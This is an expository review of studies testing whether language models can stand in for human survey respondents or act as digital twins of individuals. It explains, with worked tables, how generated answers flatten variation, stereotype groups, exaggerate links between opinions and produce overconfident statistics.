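Chen and colleagues cite work by Cao and colleagues, who fine-tuned models to match the response distributions of different countries. The models' predictions for groups improved, but they still had trouble generalizing. The results of such tests depend heavily on how the data is split between training and testing. If a model trains on some people's answers to a question and then predicts other people's answers to the same question, it can succeed by repeating the pattern of answers it has already seen. To show that it can replace a survey, it has to predict answers to questions it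 wasn't trained on.

Morris and colleagues expect that fine-tuning could reduce their system's errors, but they object that a model would need new survey data to learn opinions about new events, which defeats the purpose of the simulation. A single survey could still be worth the cost if it improved predictions for many related questions, but the model would have to generalize, which the models fine-tuned by Cao and colleagues could not do.

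## How do generated answers misrepresent groups and the range of opinion?

A synthetic survey can get the average right and still misrepresent the people it is meant to describe. In the invented example below, five real people and five synthetic respondents rate two proposals from 1 (strongly oppose) to 5 (strongly support).

| Respondent | Real: more buses | Real: more cycle lanes | Synthetic: more buses | Synthetic: more cycle lanes |
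|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Average | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Standard deviation | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The standard deviation, which measures how far answers typically lie from their average, is much smaller for the synthetic respondents, none of whom strongly supports or opposes anything. Correlation measures how closely two sets of answers rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. The correlation between ratings of the two proposals is 0.3 for the real people and 1 for the synthetic ones. Real person 4 wants more buses but not more cycle lanes, while every synthetic respondent gives both proposals the same rating.

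Comparing averages would not show whether generated answers vary less than real ones or fall outside the range that real respondents give. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) therefore examines generated respondents individually to check for both faults.

### Too little disagreement within groups

Homogenization means that generated answers vary less than those of the people they are meant to represent. Li and colleagues measured it with two questions from the 2020 ANES, on when the law should permit abortion and on policy towards unauthorized immigrants. They gave GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 3.1 a persona for each of the 395 combinations of sex, race, education and religion in their survey data. They read the probability of each option directly instead of sampling answers, so the temperature setting could not affect the result.

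The variation ratio measures the share of a group that does not give the group's most common answer, so it is 40% in a group split 60 to 40. In the real survey, the ratio was below 5% in 40% of the groups on abortion and in 30% on immigration. In the answers generated by GPT-4 and the largest Llama, it was below 5% in 80% of the groups on abortion. On immigration, it was that low in almost every group for these two models and the middle-sized Llama.

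The true difference is probably larger. The survey had about 6,500 participants in 395 groups, an average of 16 per group. Three-quarters of the participants were white, so many groups must have had only a few members. A group with one member is always unanimous, so the survey overstates how much real groups agree.

Li and colleagues suggest that models favour each group's most common answer because that answer matches the most individuals. Their results allow a test of this. The table shows the expected share of individuals matched, weighted to represent the population.

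| Method | Abortion | Immigration |
|---|---|---|
| Always give the group's most common answer | 56% | 59% |
| GPT-4 | 49% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1, largest | 47% | 55% |
| Draw answers in the group's true proportions | 44% | 45% |

The models fall between the two strategies. They concentrate on one answer per group, as the hypothesis predicts, but often on the wrong one. When the persona included all four traits, GPT-4 most often answered that abortion should be permitted only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the woman's life. Only 23% of participants chose that option, while half said abortion should always be permitted. On immigration, a program could score about 55% by always giving the sample's most common answer, which was to let unauthorized immigrants stay and qualify for citizenship if they meet certain requirements.

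The smallest Llama model was less accurate than the others, and its answers were less homogenized. Li and colleagues see this as support for a trade-off between accuracy and variety, but a weak model may spread its probability more widely just because it is less certain.

Free-text answers are also too uniform. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared four models from 2023 with 3,200 human participants across 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. On every question and nearly every measure, the models' answers varied less than those of real group members. When answers were sorted into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 tended to cover only three. Part of the difference on this measure may come from the method, because people rated their own answers while GPT-3.5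 rated the models'.

One question was what it is like to be non-binary in America. The models often wrote about how hard it is to have one's pronouns ignored. Some participants gave more complicated accounts, including one who identified as transmasculine and used both "he" and "they".

### Errors about particular groups

*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared answers from three leading models with ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada. The questions covered seven topics, including health, crime and values. The models answered as personas representing groups defined by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment. Their answers for these groups were less accurate than giving every group the survey's average answer.

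A model can be less accurate than that simple method even if it correctly identifies which group agrees more. Suppose that 55% of women and 45% of men agree with a statement. Using the average, 50%, for both groups gives an error of 5 points for each. A model that estimates 70% for women and 30% for men gets the direction right but is off by 15 points for each. If the model's overall average is correct, more than doubling the true gap always produces larger errors than assuming no gap. Chen and colleagues found that their models inflated gaps between groups two- to fourfold.

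The models in Ratto's study made larger errors for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. Smith reported that Pew's digital twins also did especially badly for Black adults. They did poorly for Republicans too, so the problem was not limited to small groups. Ratto also found that different models sometimes distorted the same group in different ways on the same question, so a correction that works for one model may make another less accurate.

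A model may also describe a group as outsiders imagine it. To test this, Wang and colleagues asked people to write as members of their own group and to imitate members of another, then checked which set of texts the models' answers resembled more. For the question about what it is like to have a given identity in America, they made 24 comparisons per group, applying six measures of similarity to each of four models. The answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 23 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people.

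Outsider portrayal is a risk for some groups and questions, but not all. On political questions, it still appeared in 32 of 48 comparisons for non-binary people, but in only 15 of 48 for White people. It did not appear when the task was to judge whether a message was offensive or to rephrase a text positively.

Asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". Wang and colleagues attribute such misrepresentations to the training text, in which writers rarely state their own identity. A sentence that mentions a blind person may well come from someone who can see. Likewise, White Americans seldom mention their own race, so other people may write much of the text that identifies them as White.

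When the prompt used a name such as Darnell Pierre instead of "a Black man", the answers were often closer to what Black participants had written, though they still differed and the change didn't help with every model. Names made less difference for White men and women.

### Why models both flatten and exaggerate

Some researchers report that models make members of a group seem too alike, while others report that models exaggerate differences between groups. These findings often concern different quantities. Wang and colleagues measured variation within each group, and Chen and colleagues measured the share of total variation that lies between groups. Too little variation within groups can make that share too large.

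Giving every persona its party's most common answer can widen or narrow the gap between parties. If 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans agree with a statement, the gap grows from 20 points to 100. If 80% and 60% agree, every persona in both parties agrees and the gap disappears. In both cases, disagreement within each party is lost.

Chen and colleagues' measure, eta squared, is the share of the variation in answers that group membership accounts for. In the first example, with parties of equal size, it is 4% for the real people and 100% for the model. In the American survey they used, political views accounted for about 10% of the variation in people's attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% of the variation in the models' answers.

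Generated answers can also understate differences between groups. Li and colleagues cite work by Julien Boelaert and colleagues, who found that models' answers varied much less from group to group than people's did. Ratto found that models erased group differences in reports of access to services and other personal experiences, but exaggerated differences by education, sex and race on specific questions. The models also rarely reproduced which groups differed most.

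Models exaggerate group differences even when they state a probability for every option, so the exaggeration cannot come only from giving each group its most common answer. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 stated probabilities, it came much closer to the overall response distributions in the American survey, but its median excess in eta squared (the share of variance in answers associated with group membership) rose from 0.08 to 0.10. Sonnet apparently overestimated how much the groups differ.

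This makes a common validation check less useful, namely testing whether generated answers reproduce known relationships between traits and opinions. *Necessary for What?* (2026) points out that a model can pass by answering from the group label alone. If the test only asks whether Democrats support a policy more than Republicans do, caricatured answers will pass easily.

### How opinions fit together

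Americans who support stricter gun laws are more likely than others to support abortion rights, although neither view logically implies the other. Political scientists call the strength of such links constraint. When constraint is high, knowing one of a person's opinions makes it much easier to predict the rest.

Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, compared 28 language models with the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 attitude questions. One of their measures is based on the first principal component, a weighted sum of all the answers. The weights are chosen so that this single score per person captures as much of the variation as possible. For two questions with a positive correlation *r*, after putting the answers on a common scale, the share it captures is

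*(1 + r) / 2*

This share is 65% for the real people in the table about buses and cycle lanes, and 100% for the synthetic ones. With 52 questions, a high share means that most opinions line up along one dimension, such as left to right.

Constraint was substantially higher in the models' answers than in people's, both on this measure and on another that considers all the correlations at once. When Barrie and Cerina controlled for the persona's traits, constraint fell far more in the models than in people, so the traits in the prompt accounted for a larger part of the links between the models' opinions. Among real people with the same background, opinions are still correlated for other reasons.

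The models also overemphasized the main dimension and missed weaker patterns. Some people, for example, want both higher taxes on the rich and stricter limits on immigration. If a model places every persona on a single left-right scale, such people become rare or disappear. A campaign looking for voters who might switch parties would probably be most interested in these people.

Argyle and colleagues found no such excess in GPT-3, but their prompts already contained a real participant's combination of opinions. Barrie and Cerina's personas contained only demographic traits, so the models had to supply the combinations of opinions.

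### The musical tastes of 554,940 synthetic respondents

A study of musical taste shows that an average strength of association can be misleading even when it is right. In *Tastes without distinction*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) created a persona for each of 9,249 participants in a 2012 American arts survey, using the participant's age, sex, race, ethnicity, education, income and place of residence. GPT-4.1 answered 30 times for each persona, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 answered 15 times each, for a total of 554,940 synthetic respondents. Each respondent stated which of 17 musical genres it liked.

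The synthetic respondents liked far more genres than real participants did, averaging 40% to 46% of the genres, depending on the model, compared with 24%. Only 19% of real participants liked folk music, but 82% of GPT-4.1's respondents did. Classic rock was liked by 51% of real participants and at least 95% of each of the three models' respondents.

To measure how tastes go together, Ma and colleagues used Cramér's V, which is 0 when liking one genre is unrelated to liking another and 1 when one determines the other. Its average over all 136 pairs of genres was 0.26 for people and 0.25 for the models. But the models had the wrong pairs:

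| Pair of genres | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Blues and classic rock | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Classical music and opera | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| Country and bluegrass | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Hip-hop and bluegrass | 0.07 | 0.61 |

Across all the pairs, the models' associations had a correlation of only 0.06 with the human ones. Cramér's V measures the strength of an association but not its direction. In the last row, synthetic hip-hop fans probably avoid bluegrass rather than like it, because the models tied both genres closely to race. Among real participants with otherwise similar traits, white people were 12 points more likely than others to like bluegrass and 11 points less likely to like hip-hop. In the generated data, these differences were about 50 and 43 points.

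Women in the survey were 5 percentage points more likely than men to like country music, but the models nearly erased this difference. They also reversed the racial difference for pop, which was more popular among white people than non-white people in the survey. And they linked classical music and jazz to income, a pattern that Ma and colleagues associate with the mid-20th century and that was largely absent from the 2012 data.

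Ma and colleagues, unlike Ratto, did not find that models were generally worse at simulating disadvantaged groups. With all genres combined, the models matched the tastes of white, richer or better-educated people slightly less well. They matched white participants' tastes better than others' for popular genres but worse for the rest. The groups that a model represents worst on health or employment may therefore differ from those it represents worst on music.

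### Training text, post-training and the persona prompt

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar and colleagues, 2023) compared models' answers with those of 60 groups of Americans. According to *synthetic respondents*, an online table of research in this field, every human group represented American public opinion better than any of the models did, and training on human feedback worsened the models' match with the groups. The models it tested are now old, but the study established that an assistant's opinions are not a neutral average of the public's.

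The caricatures may come from the training text. Ma and colleagues suggest that it contains many statements that opera is for the elite and hip-hop for the young, but little information about what ordinary people listen to. This might also explain why models reproduce political opinions better than musical tastes, since people often argue about politics in writing. This account fits Kozlowski and colleagues' finding that partisan personas differ in much the same way as partisan texts. But Ma and colleagues call their explanation a conjecture, and their study could not separate it from other causes.

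The best evidence suggests that the loss of variety comes from post-training. *SimBench* compared models before and after post-training and linked part of their loss of accuracy to narrower output. Ma and colleagues add that rewarding models for being agreeable may make them agree too readily that they like a genre.

Wang and colleagues instead attribute the flattening to the loss used in pretraining, although a model minimizes that loss by matching the frequencies in the text. They also found flattening in Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, whose developers had removed moralizing answers from its training examples, so moralizing alone is unlikely to be the cause. But the model still learned from examples of assistant responses, so the result doesn't show that pretraining is the cause.

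The persona prompt also affects the answers, and the evidence for this is more direct because researchers can change the prompt while keeping the model the same. When Li and colleagues described a persona only by sex, race and education, GPT-4's most common answer was that abortion should always be permitted. When they added religion, it became that abortion should be permitted only in exceptional cases. They then estimated the opinions of all women by combining the detailed personas' answers, weighted by each group's size. The match with real women's answers was about 35%, compared with about 50% when the prompt mentioned only sex. In a real survey, combining the answers of smaller groups in this way always gives the answers of the larger group.

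Personas do not always have such large effects. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) gave two small open models questions from the American part of the World Values Survey, with and without demographic details. Adding the details did not consistently bring the models' answers closer to people's. The answers to most questions hardly changed, but the answers to a few changed a lot.

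### Attempts to restore variety

Raising the temperature is the easiest way to get more varied answers. Wang and colleagues tried it with GPT-4, but the text became nonsense at a temperature of 1.4. One of their four measures of variety, based on unusual wording, reached the human level only at that temperature, and the other three still fell short. Multiple-choice answers cannot become nonsense in this way, but a high temperature pushes all the options towards equal shares, whatever people think.

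Random variation also makes simulated respondents inconsistent. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), which tries to make personas both varied and stable, includes a baseline that draws answers at random from the overall response shares, without a language model. This baseline scored 0 for reliability, compared with 1 for the human data, presumably because each run gives every respondent new random answers.

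Li and colleagues propose "synthetic variation", in which a researcher simulates men by questioning personas for many subgroups of men and weighting their answers by subgroup size. This can produce a wider range of answers than asking for a man's opinion. However, it uses the same detailed personas that lowered the match for women on abortion from about 50% to 35%. The added variety also comes from differences between subgroups, which models often exaggerate, and the answers within each subgroup may still be nearly unanimous.

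Asking models for a probability for every option improved the overall distributions in Chen and colleagues' tests but had an inconsistent effect on group differences. On the World Values Survey, the median excess in eta squared fell from 0.14 to 0.05 for the larger Llama model but stayed at about 0.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Researchers who only want a wide range of ideas have an easier task. Wang and colleagues found that random personas, with details such as a cat named George, usually produced more distinct responses than personas based on race, gender or age. They did not compare these responses with people's, so the method suits tasks that don't depend on how common each response is, such as brainstorming or testing a product for unexpected problems.

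Another approach is to tell the model something that a real person believes. Chuang, Nirunwiroj and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Demographics*, used a human survey to map how opinions on 64 topics are connected. Giving the models demographic traits alone did not align their opinions with people's. Adding one real opinion greatly improved the match on related topics, but not on unrelated ones. This approach therefore requires at least one real person's answer for each synthetic respondent.

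## Can a model predict the answers of a particular person?

Chuang and colleagues added a single real opinion to their prompts, but a digital twin uses far more personal data, often hundreds of answers or a long interview. Twins usually predict a person's answers a little better than demographic personas do, but they are much less reliable on questions unlike those in the personal data.

### How researchers build and score a twin

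Testing a twin requires two sets of answers from the same person, one to put in the prompt and one held back to check the predictions. *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) used interviews for the prompt. An AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 Americans for about two hours, following a script that sociologists had written for another project and adding its own follow-up questions. It asked for their life story and their views on subjects such as policing. To predict a person's answers, the researchers put the whole transcript, about 6,500 words on average, into GPT-4o's prompt and told the model to imitate the person.

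*Twin-2K-500* uses survey answers instead. Its 2,058 participants answered more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. The full record of one person's questions and answers is about 128,000 characters long. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) points out that no set of inputs to a twin fully captures the person.

How hard the test is depends on which answers researchers hold back. If the prompt contains a person's view on income tax, predicting their view on inheritance tax is fairly easy. So when Park and colleagues built some twins from survey answers, they removed all answers in the same category as the test question.

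Some researchers count only exact matches as correct predictions, while others give partial credit for near misses. With partial credit, a prediction of 6 on a scale from 1 to 7 for a person who answered 5 has an accuracy of 0.83, because it is off by one step out of a possible six.

A correlation can compare answers across questions or across people. Suppose a model predicts the average rating of holidays and of visits to the dentist for everyone. It will correctly rank holidays higher for nearly everyone, so its correlation across questions will be high. But its predictions are the same for each person, so they don't show who likes holidays more than others do, and there is no correlation across people. A company looking for likely buyers needs a model with a high correlation across people.

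### What an accuracy of 0.85 means

Park and colleagues tested their twins on 177 questions from the General Social Survey. People do not always give the same answer twice, so the participants took the survey again two weeks later. The team divided each twin's accuracy by its person's own consistency:

*relative accuracy = share of answers the twin matches / share of answers the person repeats*

| | Answers matched, out of 100 | Relative accuracy |
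|---|---|---|
| The same person two weeks later | 81 | 1.00 |
| Twin based on the interview | 69 | 0.85 |
| Persona based on age, sex, race and ideology | about 58 | 0.71 |
| Random choice | 27 | 0.33 |

The twins therefore got about 69% of the answers right. Random choice would get 27% right, a relative accuracy of 0.33. Subtracting those 27 points from both the twin's score and the person's lowers the twin's relative accuracy from 0.85 to 0.77. The interview added about 11 correct answers per 100 to what four demographic traits provided.

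Relative accuracy can also exceed 1. Suppose a person is asked the same question twice and has a 90% chance of answering "agree" each time. Their two answers match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), while a twin that always predicts "agree" matches their answer 90% of the time, for a relative accuracy of 1.10. The reliability figure for Colgate-Palmolive's method can exceed 100% for a similar reason.

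The interviews also improved predictions of personality. But in economic games, in which participants decided how to share real money, the interview twins' errors were about as large as those of the demographic personas.

### Nineteen studies of digital twins

The most extensive test of twins on new questions is *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, which Tianyi Peng and colleagues posted in 2025 and *Science Advances* later published. They invited people from *Twin-2K-500* back for 19 preregistered studies on subjects such as privacy, hiring algorithms and luxury goods. The studies measured 164 outcomes among 1,784 people, and GPT-4.1, acting as each person's twin, answered the same questions.

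| Information in the prompt | Accuracy, with credit for near misses | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic traits | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All the personal data | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The twins' accuracy was 0.748, only 0.119 higher than the 0.629 that random answers score. Twins built from more than 500 of a person's answers were only 0.002 more accurate than those built from demographics, a difference that was not statistically significant. The additional answers did improve the correlation, but only to 0.197, so the twins' responses account for about 4% of the variation between people.

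Peng and colleagues give an example of how the correlation can improve while accuracy does not. Two people of the same age, sex and education rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4. Demographic personas might give 3 for both, while full twins might give 3 and 5. Every prediction is wrong by one point, but only the twins rank the two people correctly.

The twins' average answers were off by 0.35 standard deviations, or about 18 percentage points for a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly. The team groups the twins' errors into five distortions:

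- Too little individuality: the twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer to the answers of a model that knew nothing about the person than to the person's own.
- Stereotyping: the twins' answers were closer still to those of personas with only demographic traits.
- Unequal accuracy: twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance.
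- Ideological bias: twins trusted other people more than their human counterparts did, and were more accepting of hiring algorithms and targeted advertising.
- Excessive rationality: twins tended to answer factual questions perfectly and avoided many ordinary errors of judgement.

Other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not solve the problem. The best version, GPT-4.1 at a temperature of 0, reached a correlation of 0.232.

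The twins' weak predictions may be due as much to the personal data as to the language model. Peng and colleagues gave the same data to XGBoost, a conventional machine-learning program that also learned from other participants' answers to the question it was predicting. Even with answers from 650 people, its correlation stayed below 0.29. The twins, which had seen no answers to the question, did as well as XGBoost did with answers from about 180 people. The twins may therefore use their data well, even though 500 answers about personality and reasoning are little help in predicting what someone thinks of a hiring algorithm.

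### The reply from the twins' developers

Peng and colleagues objected that the interviews in the earlier study by Park's team were not public and that some test questions might have closely resembled the interview questions. In a revised version from late 2026, Park and colleagues compared all 54,694 pairs of interview and survey questions and removed 27 survey questions that were too similar. They also replaced GPT-4o with Claude Opus 5.5.

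The interview twins now matched 69.4% of answers, and twins based on surveys did about as well. Combining the two sources added about three percentage points. In the first version, the interview twins had been clearly better than the survey twins, but that comparison had removed whole categories of related answers. The revision removed only the answers to the test questions, which may explain why the survey twins caught up.

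The revised study also checked for several of the distortions that Peng's team had described. Demographic personas agreed with a model that knew nothing about the person 75% of the time, and with the person only 61% of the time. For twins with both interview and survey data, these figures were 64% and 73%, so the twins had become more like the person than like the generic model. The extra data reduced other distortions too:

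| Measure | Demographic personas | Interview and survey twins | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers, relative to people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Share of variation along one main dimension | 43% | 24% | 14% |
| Average correlation of attitudes with ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Size of experimental effects, relative to people's | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |

This improvement comes from the data, because both columns of simulated answers use the same model. But the twins still exaggerated the typical experimental effect almost fivefold. In the economic games, they predicted no better than a program that gave everyone the average choice, and their choices remained too rational. Park and colleagues write that their findings do not establish that simulated answers can or should replace human ones. Three of them cofounded Simile, which sells such simulations, and a fourth holds shares in it,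 though they collected the data before the company existed.

The two teams' results conflict less than they appear to, because the twins had different information to work from. Park's survey twins were given the person's answers to many other General Social Survey questions, while Peng's had to predict answers about subjects that their personal data barely covered.

### Which personal data help?

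Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, had several models predict people's answers to a standard test of five personality traits, such as extraversion. The models usually did best with all the available information about a person, but they did almost as well with only the answers most closely related to the five traits. Demographics alone were much less useful.

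The twins were weaker at reproducing errors of judgement. Each of the six models reproduced between 5 and 11 of 16 effects found in people. One experiment gives people a high or low number and then asks how many African countries there are. People's estimates tend to drift towards the number, but Qwen 2.5 Max gave the correct answer, 54, in 99.95% of cases. In a vaccine scenario, about 45% of people typically refuse the vaccine, but the refusal rates reported for five of the models ranged from 0.2% to 9.4%.

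Zhang and Ma also found that twins reproduced the overall pattern of a person's answers much better than the differences between people on a single question. On the judgement tasks, most correlations across people were below 0.30, and about half were no better than chance. They conclude that twins are useful only for the traits, tasks and kinds of claim where human data have shown that they work.

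Political surveys give a model more relevant information, but a conventional program can use it too. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a survey of 1,206 people after Taiwan's 2024 election. They gave three open models each person's five background traits and answers to 28 questions, then had the models predict the person's answers to 14 other questions, each related to at least one of the 28.

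| Method | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Most common answer to each question | 46.6% |
| Logistic regression, background traits only | 47.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 47.6% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 51.3% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 52.1% |
| Random forest, background traits and 28 answers | 58.3% |

The random forest, which combines many decision trees, learned from about 960 other people's answers to the same 14 questions. The language models received no such examples. Ku and colleagues emphasize that the best language model, Qwen, reached about 90% of the random forest's accuracy, but always giving the most common answer reaches 80% of that accuracy. Qwen improved on this baseline by 5.5 points, less than half of the random forest's 11.7-point gain.

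The test was also easier than predicting answers to a new question, because the prompt included the share of the population that chose each answer. A researcher would normally have to run a survey to learn those shares.

The models did best on matters closely tied to party. They averaged 67% accuracy in predicting which party a person thought would best improve welfare, slightly above the random forest's 66%. On a scale from independence to unification with China, they matched only 23% of answers, compared with 56% for the random forest. The scale has 11 points, which makes exact matches harder for both methods. Ku and colleagues suggest that safety training may make the models hedge on this subject, but removing that training improved one model's answers and worsened another's.

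### Models trained on human choices

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built Centaur by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B on more than 10 million choices that about 60,000 people had made in 160 psychological experiments.

In the main test, the team trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants in each experiment and used it to predict the choices of the rest. Centaur typically gave the choice a person made a probability of about 64%, compared with 56% for the original Llama and 57% for specialized psychological models. (These are geometric averages calculated from the published scores.) Centaur also improved on Llama in experiments outside its training data, including one that changed the story of a familiar task from spaceships to magic carpets and another that tested logical reasoning.

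Centaur's input in these tests included the participant's earlier choices in the same experiment, so it could pick up a habit such as repeating a choice that had just been rewarded. A survey twin lacks this advantage. The twins that Peng and colleagues built on Centaur did worse than the ones built on GPT-4.1.

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), which many of Centaur's developers worked on, used a larger collection of experiments, with about 208,000 participants. Pretrained models predicted human choices better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. Adding details such as a participant's age, nationality, education and questionnaire scores made practically no difference to predictions about individuals, perhaps because the participants' earlier choices already contained most of the useful information. Centaur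 again predicted behaviour better on tasks outside its training data, so training a model on human choices can have some general benefit.

### Thirty reworded moral scenarios

Language models have matched people's moral judgements almost perfectly, but changing one or two words in a scenario can greatly reduce that agreement. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues reworded 30 scenarios from earlier studies to change their meaning. Each of the 374 human participants rated either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical).

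| Scenario | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to *shame* him | −2.9 | −3.9 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to *shave* him | 0.5 | −3.8 |
| Campaigning to release *wrongfully* convicted prisoners | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| Campaigning to release *rightfully* convicted prisoners | −1.4 | 3.8 |

Centaur's ratings correlated with people's at 0.99 on the original scenarios and 0.61 on the reworded ones. The original Llama's correlation fell from 0.99 to 0.64, so training on human choices did not help here. The rewording moved people's average ratings by 2.2 points, Centaur's by 1.25 and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42.

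Schröder and colleagues argue that a language model applies what it has learned to similar sequences of tokens, whereas people respond to similar meanings. The results fit this argument, but the size of the drop partly reflects the choice of scenarios. In the original set, people rated every act either about −2 or lower, or 2.4 or higher, so a program that only sorted the acts into good and bad would have correlated with their ratings at about 0.99. Many reworded acts fell near the middle of the scale, where finer judgement matters. Some were also bizarre, such as closing a lift door on an elderly mosquito. The models were old or small by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may respond to the changed words more often.

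### Why new questions are hard

A model has no published results to draw on when a question is new. It must infer which of the person's known views are relevant and how that person would weigh them. For example, knowing that someone supports both lower taxes and better public transport isn't enough to tell whether they would pay a new charge to fund buses.

Peng and colleagues tested whether twins share people's tendency to stay with an option that someone has already selected for them. The twins strongly reproduced this effect in a classic published experiment but not in a newly designed one. The team thinks the twins had probably learned the classic result from the training text. A test based on famous experiments may therefore be a poor guide to how a twin will do in a new study.

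Park and colleagues found that their interviews contained the answers to about one survey question in ten and gave a model a basis for inferring the answers to another four in ten. For example, a model can infer that a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. They also warn that an interview about fashion would be a poor basis for predicting answers about exercise.

More conversation with a person does not necessarily help a model predict their answers in new situations. HugAgent, a test by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and elsewhere, used interviews with 54 people about health care, public surveillance and housing. According to Huxiu's *麻省理工等提出HugAgent* (2026), a Chinese news report on the test, the best accuracy was 78% for people's current beliefs and 69% for their answers in new hypothetical situations. People repeated 86% of their own answers after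 two weeks. A personal interview raised GPT-4o's accuracy in new situations from 40% to 63%. But as the number of interview rounds increased, the accuracy of another model, Qwen2.5-32B, fell from 62% to 59%.

The main difficulty was predicting whether a new situation would change someone's mind at all. Huxiu reports that, on health care, GPT-4o was right about this only 49% of the time, but when it predicted a change, it got the direction right 89% of the time. The interviews apparently revealed which considerations mattered to a person, but not how strong a consideration had to be to change their position.

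## How do wrong generated answers lead a study astray?

Standard survey statistics assume that real people gave the answers. When a researcher applies them to generated answers, the margin of error covers only random variation, not the model's bias, so a wrong result can look very precise.

### More answers do not remove bias

Suppose that 52% of a population support a proposal, but a model's synthetic respondents support it 57% of the time. The usual 95% margin of error for a share *p* among *n* answers is

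*1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)*

With 10,000 synthetic answers, the margin of error is about 1 percentage point, so the interval runs from about 56% to 58% and excludes the true value of 52%. A random sample of 500 people has a margin of about 4.4 points, but its interval will contain the true value about 95% of the time.

The expected squared error of an estimate is its squared bias plus its random variance. The table gives this error in squared percentage points.

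| Answers | Bias | Expected squared error | Chance that the interval contains 52% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 synthetic | 5 points | 49.5 | 82% |
| 1,000 synthetic | 5 points | 27.5 | 11% |
| 10,000 synthetic | 5 points | 25.2 | Almost zero |
| 500 human | None | 5.0 | 95% |

Generating more answers lowers the expected error a little but makes the interval around the estimate far less likely to contain the true value. Even an unlimited number of generated answers would leave a squared error of 25, about the same as the error from a random sample of 100 people.

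Real surveys have biases too. If the survey of 500 people overstated support by 3 points, its expected squared error would be 9 + 5, or 14, still well below the simulation's 25. If it overstated support by 5 points, it would be no better than the simulation.

Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, use a similar idea to estimate a model's effective human sample size, roughly the number of real respondents whose answers would be as informative as the simulation. They tested eight models on 385 opinion questions from Pew surveys and 412 mathematics questions for school students. GPT-4o came closest to people on the opinion questions. On the mathematics questions, the intervals had to be wide for all eight models to allow for their errors, so simulated students were a poor guide to how many real students would answer correctly.

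Tan and Zrnic (2026), in *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability*, measured how often ordinary intervals fail on real survey questions. They first used ratings of social and political groups that James Bisbee and colleagues had generated with GPT-3.5. They calculated 33 intervals as if these ratings were human data. Each interval was meant to contain the true average at least 85% of the time, but only one did.

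Their second test used GPT-4o and Pew's questions about approval of the president. For each of 48 combinations of survey date and region, they estimated one interval for approval in the president's party and another for approval in the opposing party. In every case, at least one of the two intervals missed the real figure. GPT-4o overstated approval in the president's party and understated it in the other. For the two most recent surveys, its estimates were near 95% for the president's party and near zero for the other. Real approval across all the surveys ranged from about 60% to 85% in the president's party and from 3% to 17% in the other.

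### Ratings of 16 groups by GPT-3.5

Bisbee and colleagues (2024) examined how generated answers would affect ordinary political research. They used feeling thermometers, questions that ask people to rate a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). For each of 7,530 participants in the 2016 and 2020 American National Election Studies, they wrote a persona with ten traits, including age, income, ideology and party. GPT-3.5 rated 16 groups, such as Muslims, liberals and Republicans, 30 times as each persona, producing more than 3.6 million ratings.

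Overall, the model ranked the groups in much the same order as people did, and every synthetic average was within one standard deviation of the human one. That is a loose standard, because people's ratings of the same group vary widely. But among supporters of one party, some averages were off by 10 to 20 points, and the personas were more hostile to the other side than real partisans were.

The generated ratings also varied much less than the human ones, a case of homogenization. This can mislead a researcher who uses generated answers to decide how many people to recruit. Bisbee and colleagues considered a study testing whether partisans' preference for their own party over the other had grown since 2012, when it averaged 47.4 points.

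| | Human ratings | Generated ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Growth since 2012 | 7.8 points | 12.5 points |
| Standard deviation | 31.4 points | 16.1 points |
| Participants needed for a 99% chance of detecting it | About 300 | 33 |

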